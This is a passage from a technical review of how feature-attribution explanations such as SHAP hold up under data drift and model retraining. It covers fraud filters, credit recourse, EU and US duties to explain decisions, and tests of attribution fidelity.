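Rao and Rojas have better evidence elsewhere in the paper. In the test period, the model scored a day just before a trough higher than another day 89% of the time. They also tracked the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, over a moving window of 63 trading days. It stayed near zero except around October 2023 and April 2025, the only two troughs in the test period, so the errors were largest when the relation to the outcome mattered. Rao and Rojas attribute the spikes to the difficulty of those moments, which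 is plausible. But a model that always predicted a probability of zero would also have done well in the quiet months, and two troughs are too few to establish whether the relation held.

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested whether SHAP rankings change when a fixed model's predictions get worse, by adding noise to the inputs of random forests and boosted trees. On one synthetic dataset, the forest's probability of ranking a positive case above a negative one fell from 95% to 85%, but its top five features stayed in the same order. In another test, on records of criminal defendants, this probability hardly changed (70.8% to 70.7%), but only four of the top ten features kept their positions. Whether a ranking changes is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the predictions have got worse.

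Zafar and colleagues call the change covariate drift, but it is also concept drift, because noise in the recorded inputs weakens their relation to the outcome. In another experiment, they altered the defendants' age and race. The false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the other group. Age wasn't among the top five SHAP features before or after the change, so someone who monitored only those features would have had no warning. Zafar and colleagues therefore combine SHAP with other monitors, including a simple decision tree that imitates the model. The combined system raised an alarm in all 22 of their main tests, but all involved changed data, so the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm.

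### Detecting shifts in explanations

A ranking reduces thousands of attributions to one average per feature. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, compare the whole distribution of attributions instead. They keep the model fixed and compute SHAP values for held-out cases from the old period and for cases from the new one. Then they train a classifier to predict a case's period from its SHAP values. If the classifier does no better than chance on cases it hasn't seen, the model treats the two sets of cases alike. If it does better, the classifier's weights indicate which features' attributions have shifted. Lucas and colleagues applied the same idea to the inputs themselves to tell one day's card payments from another's.

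In one of their examples, the model returns $x_1+x_2$. At first $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2, and then the two ranges swap. The distribution of predictions stays the same, so a bank that monitored only the outputs would not notice the swap. The average size of the SHAP values rises from 0.25 to 1 for both features. A ranking would not show the change either, because the features are tied before and after the swap, but the classifier detects it easily.

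Another example changes only the correlation between two features, from 0 to 0.2. The outcome is their product plus a little noise. Statistical tests on 50,000 cases found no difference in either feature alone, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, but the p-values for the SHAP values were below $10^{-147}$. The SHAP values shift because each feature is attributed half of the product, and the correlation raises the average product from 0 to 0.2. With so many cases, even a small shift produces a tiny p-value, so the classifier's accuracy is a better guide to the size of the change.

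The method is also unaffected by input changes that don't matter to the model. When Mougan and colleagues shifted a feature that was irrelevant to the outcome, the inputs changed but the explanations didn't. They then tested the method on census data, using a model trained on 2014 data from California to predict whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes. Among the places they tested in 2018, explanations had shifted least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference.

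The method uses no labels, so it can't detect a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome, as Mougan and colleagues acknowledge. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* adds that a pure concept shift doesn't affect the model, which is true if the model is fixed. An adaptive model changes once it learns from new labels. Its explanations then shift because its parameters are new, and the classifier can't distinguish this from a shift in the inputs.

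A bank may be more interested in why its filter suddenly flags more payments. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) explains a change in a fixed model's average prediction by changes in the sizes of subgroups. If the model is a decision tree, its average prediction depends only on the share of cases that go each way at each split. The method uses Shapley values to divide the change among the splits. For a tree that predicts Californian house prices, the average prediction was \$60,400 higher in high-income areas than in low-income areas. More than half of the difference arose because, in high-income areas, a larger share of houses had over six rooms and a smaller share of those houses had more than one bedroom.

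Bewley and colleagues analyse each tree in a forest separately and choose the one that leaves the smallest part of the change unexplained. In a forest of 100 trees that predicted whether breast tumours were malignant, the unexplained part ranged from 0.4% to 31%. This part is a net total, so it can be small only because positive and negative effects cancel out. Several trees may also explain the change about equally well with different subgroups.

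### Explaining the drift itself

An analyst who wants to know what changed in the data does not need the bank's fraud filter. In *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) train a separate model to predict from each case's features when it occurred, then apply an ordinary explanation method to that model. If nothing has changed, the features contain no information about the date. If the model can predict the date, the features it relies on are the ones that changed. This ranking describes the data, so distance can come first even if the fraud filter does not use it.

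They tested this on streams of 1,000 cases, altering one to five features from a random point in the middle third onwards. With permutation importance, a random forest identified a single altered feature perfectly when its values had shifted by a large amount. It scored 0.84 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when they instead shuffled the feature's values, which leaves the feature's own distribution intact and only breaks its relation to the other features. A small neural network did no better than chance when they shuffled five features. In a simulated water network, the method identified two faulty pressure sensors, though with some delay.

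In *Analysis of Drifting Features*, Hinder, Jakob and Hammer (2020) count a feature as drifting if its distribution changes given some set of other features, because data can change while each feature's own distribution stays the same. They also distinguish features that induce drift from those that drift only because others do. When someone heats a closed cylinder of gas, temperature and pressure both rise, but the pressure at any given temperature stays the same, so temperature accounts for the whole change. Likewise, if cardholders travel more and foreign-currency payments rise only as a result, a bank needs to investigate only the travel.

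The outcome can also be one of the features, which makes this approach useful for finding concept drift. If the fraud label helps to predict a payment's date when the other features are already known, the chance of fraud for such payments has changed. This is equivalent to testing whether the date helps to predict fraud, so it also needs fraud labels.

An importance score for the drift still doesn't show how a feature changed. To show this, Hinder and colleagues suggest counterfactuals, which pair a case from before the change with a similar one from after it. They tested this on a stream of handwritten digits in which 7s and 8s replaced 1s and 3s, while 4s appeared throughout. The method selected only the digits that had changed, and tended to pair 1s with 7s and 3s with 8s.

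### Token rankings during fine-tuning

During fine-tuning, a developer can easily isolate the effect of new parameters by saving the model after every pass through the training data (an epoch) and running all the versions on the same examples. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, did this with two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM. One task was to judge whether a film review was positive, and the other whether a sentence answered a question. Each run lasted five epochs, with three random seeds per setting.

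After each epoch, Dhayalkar computed the attribution of every token (a word or part of a word) in 500 fixed examples. The drift $D_t$ is 1 minus the average rank correlation between the attributions after epoch $t$ and those after the epoch before. The "stabilization point" is the first epoch $t$ for which

$$\frac{D_t+D_{t+1}}{2}\;\le\;\mathrm{median}(D_2,D_3,D_4,D_5).$$

It came at epoch 3 in every run. In the ordinary runs, average accuracy at that epoch was already within one percentage point of its peak, and Dhayalkar takes this as evidence that the token rankings settle early.

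The definition largely guarantees this result. If the drift falls steadily, the median of the four values is the average of the middle two, $(D_3+D_4)/2$. Epoch 2 fails the test because $D_2$ is larger than $D_4$, and epoch 3 passes exactly. Drifts of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give epoch 3, but so do 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, even though the rankings would still be changing a great deal. The uniform result therefore shows only that drift declined during training. A fixed threshold, based on how much attributions differ between runs with different seeds, would have been more informative.

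In a second experiment, Dhayalkar planted a shortcut, a token that gave away the correct label, in 80% of the training examples but none of the validation examples. The share of attribution that went to this token peaked near epoch 3, while validation accuracy remained between 84% and 90%. That was 2 to 5 points lower than without the shortcut, but a developer with only one run would have had nothing to compare it with. The attributions did reveal the problem, although Dhayalkar knew which token to look for. The supposed stabilization point came at about the time the models relied most on the shortcut, so choosing that version for its stable rankings would have been a mistake.

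## Does an explanation still hold after the model is updated?

An explanation of a single past decision stays true after the model is updated, because the update doesn't change what the earlier snapshot did. When the payment with amount 2 and distance 1 arrived, the fraud filter had weights of $(0.5,0.4)$, so amount contributed 1.0 to the log-odds of 1.4 and distance contributed 0.4. However, the general claim that the filter gives amount more weight than distance became false after a single update.

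After an update, a bank can explain a decision with the wrong model. Suppose its filter blocks every payment with a fraud probability above 0.7, and a cardholder asks why a payment was blocked a week ago. The snapshot in use at the time gave the payment a probability of 0.802. The updated filter gives it 0.645 and wouldn't have blocked it, so the updated filter's attributions can't be the reasons for the block. The bank needs the old snapshot to answer the cardholder. An investigator who wants to know how the filter treats payments today needs the current snapshot, unless the old explanations still describe it well enough.

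### Old explanations of a retrained fraud detector

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) measured how well explanations hold up on about 590,000 card transactions with 376 features. The earliest 60% served as training data, and the rest formed four consecutive windows of 59,054 transactions each. The detector was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random until each case is separated from the rest. Cases separated in few splits get a high anomaly score, so training requires no fraud labels.

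The explanations came from ExIFFI, a method that follows a transaction down every tree. At each split, it divides the number of training cases before the split by the number on the transaction's side after it, and adds the result to the score of the feature used. A split that leaves the transaction with 10 of 1,000 cases adds 100 to the feature's score, while one that leaves it with 500 adds 2.

To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced its five highest-ranked features with their training-period medians and measured the relative change in the anomaly score. If these features matter to the forest, replacing them should change the score much more than replacing five random features. Ozechi then retrained the forest on all the data up to each window and tested the original forest's explanations on the new one.

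| Window | Fresh explanation | Original explanation | Random features | Original as a share of fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.0019 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.0019 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.0019 | 77% |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.0021 | 72% |

The original explanations had 72% to 77% of the effect of fresh ones and about 14 to 16 times the effect of random features. The gap between original and fresh explanations didn't widen over the four windows. Ozechi concludes that old explanations remain informative, but that a bank should regenerate them after every update if it needs an accurate account of the current model.

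Drift may explain less of the gap than the study's title suggests. The gap was already there in the first window and stayed about the same, as we would expect if it came mostly from explaining one random forest with the trees of another. Training two forests on the same data with different seeds, and testing each with the other's explanations, would have shown how much of the gap occurs without drift. The retrained forests also had a lot in common with the original, because even the last one got at least 60% of its training data from the original period. The gap might be larger for a bank that retrains only on recent payments.

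Ozechi also computed new explanations in each window for the original forest, without retraining it. Feature rankings in adjacent windows stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.81 to 0.83, but the effect of replacing the top five features fell by 9.1%, from 0.0349 in the first window to 0.0317 in the last. Similar rankings therefore don't guarantee equal fidelity. However, the top five features' share of total importance also fell, from 18% to 17%, so the effect may have shrunk partly because the forest was relying on more features, rather than because the explanations had become less accurate.

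The study covers one dataset, one kind of detector and one explanation method. Even with fresh explanations, the score changed by only about 4%, so the top five features account for a small part of what the forest does. Ozechi attributes the results to covariate shift because two tests found no concept drift. In one of them, adding the fraud label didn't help a classifier tell the training period from a later window. But fraud rates were only 3% to 4%, so even a large change in what fraud looks like might hardly affect that classifier's accuracy.

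### Detecting outdated attributions

Incremental estimators can keep a ranking for the whole model up to date, but a bank may also have thousands of stored explanations of individual cases. Recomputing all of them after every update would take a lot of computation and often be unnecessary, because many updates affect only some kinds of payment. *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Braun and colleagues, 2022) introduces CDLEEDS, a method for finding the explanations that need recomputing.

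It relies on the fact that SHAP values, like the attributions of many similar methods, add up to the model's output for an input $x$ minus a baseline output $\phi_t^0$:

$$\sum_j\phi_{j,t}(x)=f_t(x)-\phi_t^0.$$

If the difference between the model's output and the baseline changes between two snapshots, at least one attribution must have changed too. Checking this requires only the model's outputs. For the payment in the fraud example, the baseline is zero and the log-odds fell from 1.4 to 0.598, so the stored attributions of 1.0 and 0.4 are out of date.

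Running every stored case through every new snapshot would still take a lot of computation, and a single comparison is noisy. CDLEEDS therefore groups similar cases:

1. A tree divides the incoming cases into clusters. It adds branches where the cases in a cluster are too different and removes branches that no longer receive new cases.
2. Each cluster stores the difference between output and baseline for its latest cases, up to 200 in the experiments. The model computes each difference once, when the case arrives.
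3. A t-test compares the older half of these differences with the newer half. If they differ significantly, the method reports that attributions in that cluster have probably changed.

The baseline is the model's output for a moving average of the inputs, so it adapts as the data change.

The method can miss changes in attributions that leave their sum the same. If the fraud filter's weights moved from $(0.5,0.4)$ to $(0.3,0.8)$, the log-odds for the payment would still be 1.4, but amount would contribute 0.6 instead of 1.0 and distance 0.8 instead of 0.4. Distance would become the larger contributor without triggering an alarm. Averaging over a cluster centred on this payment wouldn't help, because the output would rise for some neighbours and fall for others. An alarm is therefore good evidence that an explanation is out of date, but the absence of one doesn't establish that the explanation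 is still valid.

Haug and colleagues trained a logistic regression on four data streams and computed SHAP values for 100 random cases at the start. They then recomputed a case's values only when the case moved to a new cluster or its cluster raised an alarm.

| Data stream | Recalculations avoided | Average deviation from up-to-date SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 80% | 0.10 |
| Bank marketing | 96% | 0.16 |
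| Answers in an IQ test | 96% | 0.45 |
| Electricity prices | 56% | 0.11 |

They call these deviations negligible because some attributions reached 17.5 in the census data and −24 in the electricity data. But comparing an average error with the largest attributions makes the error look small, and typical attributions may be far smaller. They also didn't compare the alarms with a fixed schedule. Recomputing at every fifth step would also avoid 80% of the recalculations, so the experiment doesn't show that recomputing at the alarms is better than recomputing at regular intervals.

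CDLEEDS can also detect drift in the whole stream by combining the tests from all clusters. Haug and colleagues compared it with six established detectors on 11 streams, most of which had artificial drift. They scored each detector by averaging the share of drifts it detected and the share of its alarms that were correct, so a perfect score is 1. CDLEEDS scored 0.58 and the best alternatives scored 0.56, a difference too small to matter. One of those alternatives, ADWIN, had a slightly better average rank. CDLEEDS was also slower, taking 2.3 milliseconds per update, compared with 0.14 or less for the detectors that monitor only the error rate. Its advantage is that it can show which clusters changed, and in the experiments a drift often affected only some of them.

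### Advice that fails after retraining

An outdated explanation can do the most harm when someone acts on it. For example, lenders can tell a rejected applicant what to change to get approved, which researchers call recourse. This advice usually comes from a counterfactual explanation, and the applicant may need months to follow it.

Suppose a lender approves applicants when 0.5 times their income plus 0.4 times their savings is at least 1, with both features standardised. An applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 0.5 scores 0.7 and is rejected. To be approved, the applicant could raise income by 0.6 or savings by 0.75, so the lender recommends raising income. By the time the applicant does this, retraining has changed the weights to 0.4 and 0.5. The new score is $0.4\times1.6+0.5\times0.5=0.89$, so the applicant is rejected again. Under the new model, the smallest sufficient change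 from the original application would have been to raise savings by 0.7.

According to *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023), Ferrario and Loi named such cases "unfortunate counterfactual events". Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju were the first to try to measure how often these cases occur, in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020). They trained a model on old data, generated advice for everyone it rejected, retrained it on newer or corrected data, and counted how often the new model would still reject people who followed the advice.

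The failure rate ranged from 0% to 100%. On bail decisions from 1978 and 1980, 97% or 98% of the advice from a logistic regression failed, depending on how it was generated, although the model's accuracy was 94% before retraining and 95% after. With boosted trees on the same data, less than 1% failed. On German credit data before and after a correction, a support vector machine's advice failed in every case with one method and in none with the other. A lender therefore can't assume that its old advice still works because the model's accuracy is stable.

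Rawal and colleagues also explain why cheap advice tends to be fragile. Methods that look for the smallest sufficient change usually stop just past the decision boundary, so a slight shift of the boundary is enough to undo the approval. If the distances past the boundary follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$, and the boundary of a linear model moves against the applicants by $\delta$, the share of advice that fails is

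$$1-e^{-\delta/m}.$$

A shift of 0.05 invalidates 39% of the advice when the mean distance is 0.1, and 10% when it is 0.5. The exponential distribution is a convenient assumption about how the search stops, so the exact percentages matter less than how they depend on the margin.

Researchers have since tried to find advice with enough margin to still work after the model changes. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced one such method, ROAR. Some more recent methods, described in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), treat validity as the probability that advice still works after random retraining. These methods are hard to compare because their developers tested them against different changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested six of them and two simpler methods against the same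 eight kinds of change, including retraining on resampled data, a new random initialisation, a different architecture and small random changes to the parameters. They used four datasets, with five neural networks for each and 200 changed versions of every network.

The table shows most of their results for home-equity credit applications, averaged over all eight kinds of change. The last column gives the average change per feature, in units of the feature's typical spread.

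| Method | How it chooses the advice | Valid advice that survived | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | Small change that reverses the decision | 52% | 0.44 |
| APΔS | Small change that survives random parameter changes | 95% | 0.36 |
| ROAR | Worst-case change to a local linear model | 93% | 0.48 |
| Nearest neighbour | Similar case with a favourable outcome | 83% | 0.86 |
| BetaRCE | Test against 32 retrained models | 98% | 0.92 |
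| RobX, balanced | Move towards a stable training case | 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict | Same, with a stricter stability test | 100% | 1.37 |

Only about half of the advice from the simplest method still held after the model was retrained on resampled data, even though retraining changed fewer than 5% of ordinary test predictions on average. Most applicants are far enough from the decision boundary that a small shift doesn't affect them, but this method is designed to place people close to it.

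More reliable advice usually required larger changes. Balanced RobX required more than twice as much change as the simplest method, and the strict version required 43% more than that without any measurable benefit. But on these data, APΔS required less change than the simplest method and was far more reliable. Its reliability depended heavily on the dataset and the kind of model update. On breast cancer data, 94% of its advice survived small parameter changes, which it is designed for, but only 11% survived retraining from a new random initialisation. The survival rates also exclude advice that failed on the original model, as ROAR's did for 7% of credit applicants.

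None of the eight changes represents real concept drift. The new models learned from data from the same period, apart from some randomly altered labels, so a survival rate of 100% is little evidence of what happens when the relation between savings and repayment changes. The benchmark also doesn't account for whether people can make the recommended changes or how long that takes.

A lender can avoid the problem for individual applicants by keeping the old snapshot and honouring advice based on it for a fixed period. The lender would then approve some loans that its newer model rates as too risky, but it would bear the cost instead of the applicants who followed the advice.

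### What the law requires lenders to explain

Duties to explain automated decisions mostly concern the decision the organisation actually made. Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people can ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts fraud detection, so the article could help a rejected loan applicant but not a cardholder whose payment a fraud filter blocked.

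It is not entirely clear when this right takes effect. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a consolidated copy of the provision on dates, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. A 2026 amendment postponed the main requirements for credit scoring and other listed uses to 2 December 2027, but the delay covers only requirements in Chapter III. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since August 2026.

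However, the same amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, says that if an organisation started using a high-risk system before the postponed date, the Act applies only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this exempts a credit model already in use, at least until December 2027. The provision doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change, which matters a great deal for adaptive models. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

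Data protection law already gives people a related right to an explanation. In case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

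In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives lenders 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons, and a statement that their score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

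A lender could easily breach this requirement by explaining an old refusal with a newer model, or with importances averaged over several models, as in DASH. None of these rules requires SHAP or any other attribution method, and a list of attributions alone may not satisfy them.

### Records for an explanation that can be checked later

The SHAP formula for a linear model, $w_j(x_j-\mathbb E[x_j])$, indicates most of what a bank needs to keep. It contains the model's weights, the inputs and the averages of the reference data, and the formula itself depends on the version of SHAP. The original explanation attributed 1.0 to amount and 0.4 to distance. Replacing any one of these items with a later or different one changes the result:

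| Item replaced | Example | Amount | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The weights are now $(0.179,0.240)$ | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Inputs | The card's usual spending has risen, so the same payment now has an amount of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Reference data | The average amount has risen from 0 to 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Explanation method | Observational SHAP, with normally distributed features and a correlation of 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.28 |

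In the second and third rows, distance overtakes amount even though the bank has kept the right weights. The bank therefore must store the inputs exactly as the filter received them, along with the constants it used to standardise them. Looking up the cardholder's profile later isn't enough, because the profile may have changed. For observational SHAP, the bank also needs a record of how the features varied together, such as the reference sample. For methods that rely on random sampling, it needs the random seed and the number of draws. It should also record the software version.

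If a filter changes after every labelled payment, the bank needs the exact time of each decision to match it to the right snapshot. Saving two weights with each decision is easy, but saving billions would take too much storage. For a model that large, the bank could instead save a full copy at intervals and log every update in order, then rebuild any snapshot by replaying the log. This works only if the replay uses the same data, order and learning rates, and reproduces the arithmetic closely enough to give the original output. The bank can check this easily if it saves the output with each decision.

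The bank could also compute the explanation immediately and keep only that. This takes less storage and keeps the stated reasons from changing, but nobody could later test them by altering an input, or tell a customer whether a smaller payment would have gone through. For decisions that people may challenge, the bank should keep the snapshot too. It also needs to record the threshold it applied and any decisions staff made, because the filter's probability alone doesn't determine whether a payment is blocked.

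Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications, the information used to evaluate them and the notices of reasons, all for 25 months. The rule doesn't expressly mention model versions or reference data, so a lender that kept only those documents might be unable to reproduce an applicant's score.

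## How can a ranking be tested before it is used as evidence?

A bank that has kept a snapshot and its inputs can test a ranking as well as reproduce it. To test a claim about the filter, the bank has to run the filter on altered payments. Testing a claim about fraud itself requires labels and usually means training more models. Checking whether a ranking stays the same is easier than either, but it doesn't show that the ranking is correct.

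### Altering the features that rank first

A fidelity test alters the top-ranked features and checks whether the output changes as much as the ranking implies. Ozechi's median-replacement study was one such test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the insertion curve, which researchers often use for images. They blur the image, restore its features in order of attribution, and plot the model's output, which should rise quickly if the order is right. A deletion curve removes the features in the same order, and the output should fall quickly. The fraud filter's log-odds are 1.4 for the payment with amount 2 and distance 1. Setting the amount to its average lowers them to 0.4, while setting the distance to its average lowers them only to 1.0, so a ranking that puts amount first passes the test.

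Testing a ranking by setting a feature to its average and measuring the change in output is circular for some methods. In a linear filter with independent features, that change is exactly the feature's SHAP value, so the test only repeats the calculation. The test is more informative for methods that don't alter the inputs, or for old explanations of a filter that has since changed.

Altered inputs can also be unrealistic, as in the earlier example of a model that subtracts one copy of a feature from another. Ewald and colleagues found the same problem in a fitted model. They simulated two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that differed by about 0.001 and had no relation to the outcome. A linear model with interactions, fitted to 7,000 cases, still included the term $0.36x_1-0.36x_2$. Shuffling $x_1$ makes this term alone add $2\times0.36^2\approx0.26$ to a mean squared error that was 0.01.

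The increase indicates what would happen if a fault corrupted $x_1$ and left $x_2$ intact. It doesn't show how the model handles ordinary cases, because none of them look like the shuffled ones. To test those, an analyst can redraw $x_1$ from cases with a similar $x_2$. The new value then differs from the original by about 0.001, and the predictions hardly change. Both results are correct, so anyone who reports that a model "relies on $x_1$" should state how they altered $x_1$.

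### Randomising the model's parameters

Some methods that highlight important pixels produce much the same picture whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with two tests. In the parameter-randomisation test, a researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and computes the attributions again. If they hardly change, they can't reflect what the model learned. In the data-randomisation test, the researcher trains a model on shuffled labels and checks that its attributions differ from those of the original model. Guided backpropagation, then a popular method, failed the first test and behaved much like an edge detector.

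An unchanged order after one randomisation doesn't prove a method is faulty, especially with few features. On the four payments in the earlier table, amount ranked first by average SHAP size. If an analyst drew both weights at random from the same normal distribution, amount would still rank first 70% of the time, because the amounts are on average twice as large as the distances. The analyst should randomise many times and compare the attributions' sizes as well as their order.

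The test result can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier. For the paper's own method, SplitLRP, the rank correlation between the old and new attributions was about 1.00, and a comparison of local edges gave 0.99. By these two measures, the method seemed insensitive to those layers, but structural similarity fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) deliberately leaves structural similarity out of the same test.

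*qZACH-ViT* (2026), which studies a network for medical images, found a similar conflict. After full randomisation, the network's built-in attribution map still had a cosine of 0.963 with the original, but the top 10% of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, against 0.10 by chance. Cosine is a poor measure for maps without negative values, because such maps tend to point in similar directions. Two unrelated maps of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75.

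A complementary test changes the model without changing its behaviour. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a version that shifts the inputs and adjusts the model to compensate. Suppose the bank adds 10 to every recorded amount and lowers the filter's constant term to match. Every prediction stays the same, so the attributions should too. SHAP passes because the average amount also rises by 10. A method that multiplies each weight by its input fails because it now attributes 6 to an amount that previously got 1.

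Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. *GeoXplain* (2026) found that attributions for a weather model collapsed, as they should, after the researchers randomised the whole network, but it warns that this doesn't establish scientific validity. Interventional SHAP also passes, yet it still assigns importance to suppressor variables.

### Model behaviour that attributions can't reveal

Even an attribution that depends on the model's parameters may not answer the question someone has about the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if its attributions for a sum of models are the sums of its attributions for each model. Both properties hold for SHAP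 and for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual input.

The theorem applies to classes of models that are flexible enough, which neural networks easily are. For such a class, these attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves near an input. An example with two filters shows why. Let distance vary uniformly between −2 and 2, and let its contribution to the output in filter A simply equal the distance. Filter B is the same except between 0.5 and 1.5, where its contribution follows straight lines through these points:

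$$(0.5,\,0.5)\;\to\;(0.9,\,1.1)\;\to\;(1.1,\,0.9)\;\to\;(1.5,\,1.5).$$

At a distance of 1, both contributions are 1. Both also average zero over all payments, because filter B's deviations cancel out. SHAP therefore gives distance an attribution of 1 in both filters, and so do integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. But if the distance rises to 1.1, filter A's output rises by 0.1 and filter B's falls by 0.1. Any rule that uses only the attribution must give the same answer for both filters, so it detects rising outputs exactly as often as it raises false alarms.

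Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three common uses of attributions: describing a model's local behaviour, finding spurious features, and recommending recourse. The result doesn't apply to linear models, where the attribution, the input and the input's average together determine the weight. It is also a worst-case result, so attributions may well be informative for a network whose output changes smoothly. But the attributions alone don't show whether the output changes smoothly.

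Once the question is specific enough, a researcher can answer it by running the model. Two runs are enough to tell filters A and B apart. To look for recourse, a lender can try random combinations of changes the applicant could realistically make. If at least 1% of these combinations would reverse the decision, 300 tries will find one about 95% of the time. If none of them works, successful combinations are probably rare, but some may still exist.

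### Shuffling a feature and refitting without it

Claims about the world need other measures, and two earlier examples show how much those measures can differ. In the first, the filter received two distances with a correlation of 0.9, and the best weights were $(0.5,0.5)$. In the second, it received a payment and the cardholder's usual spending, which was a suppressor, and the weights were $(1,-1)$. The table gives the change in mean squared error for one of the distances and for the suppressor, assuming normally distributed data.

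| What the analyst does | One of two distances | Suppressor | What a positive score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffles the feature | 0.50 | 2.00 | Reliance of this snapshot |
| Redraws it given the other feature | 0.10 | 1.00 | Association given the other feature |
| Refits the model without it | 0.05 | 0.50 | Association given the other feature |
| Fits a model on it alone | 0.90 | 0.00 | Association on its own |

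The first three rows give increases in error, and the last gives the reduction compared with always predicting the average. Shuffling shows what would happen if the data feed failed suddenly and the filter had no chance to adapt. Refitting shows whether the bank needs to buy the feature, because the new model can put more weight on the other distance. The current snapshot may therefore rely on the feature even if the score after refitting is small. For a filter that learns online, the analyst also has to specify the refitting method, because replaying the whole stream without the feature may give a different answer from fitting one new model to the stored payments.

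Ewald and colleagues worked out when each score supports a conclusion about association. A nonzero score from redrawing a feature implies association given the other features, whatever the model. The two refitting scores support a conclusion about association only if the fitted models are the best possible. Permutation importance implies an association between the feature alone and the outcome only if the feature is independent of the others among cases with the same outcome, which is rarely realistic. A score of zero is even harder to interpret. For example, the best model for squared error ignores a feature that affects only the spread of the outcomes, not their average.

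Ewald and colleagues simulated an outcome equal to $x_4+x_5+x_4x_5$ plus noise, where $x_4$ was a noisy copy of $x_3$. Fitting each feature alone correctly identified $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ as associated with the outcome. Permutation importance missed $x_3$, presumably because the models relied on $x_4$ instead. Redrawing and refitting identified only $x_5$, which they consider the correct answer.

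However, $x_4$ contains information that $x_3$ lacks, so it is also associated with the outcome given the other features. Removing it would triple the lowest achievable error, from 0.01 to 0.03. But $x_4$ can look irrelevant on their plot, because every score is scaled relative to the largest and removing $x_5$ adds about 2 to the error.

The suppressor gets a positive score in three of the four rows. Haufe and colleagues point out that tests based on removing features therefore favor methods that rate suppressors as important. Retraining after removing a feature doesn't solve this, because the new model also does worse without the suppressor. Fitting a model on each feature alone identifies the suppressor, but the same test would rate both coin flips in the earlier example as unimportant.

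### Data with known informative features

Researchers can also test methods on artificial data whose informative features they know. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* used 100 datasets at each of five signal strengths, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels in two classes. The signal that distinguished the classes was in the upper and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class was in the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. A classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left, which made the upper right pixels suppressors.

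They trained logistic regression on 800 images from each dataset and scored each method by how well it separated informative from uninformative pixels. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every informative pixel ranks above every uninformative one. With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfect, but the median scores of LIME and permutation importance were only about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through a network layer by layer, did moderately well. Activation patterns and the method that averages the model's output at each value of a feature both scored close to 1.

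Permutation importance scored the lower left corner, which contained only signal, much lower than the upper right corner, which contained only distractor. An analyst who used it to find where the classes differ would have picked the wrong corner.

The activation pattern's success is unsurprising, because it estimates almost exactly what the benchmark defines as informative, which is a pixel's statistical relation to the class. The classifier did use the upper right corner, so this result counts against permutation importance as evidence about the data but not as a measure of what the classifier relies on. Permutation importance also produced sparse maps, which this score penalises, but it ranked low on a second score that doesn't penalise sparsity.

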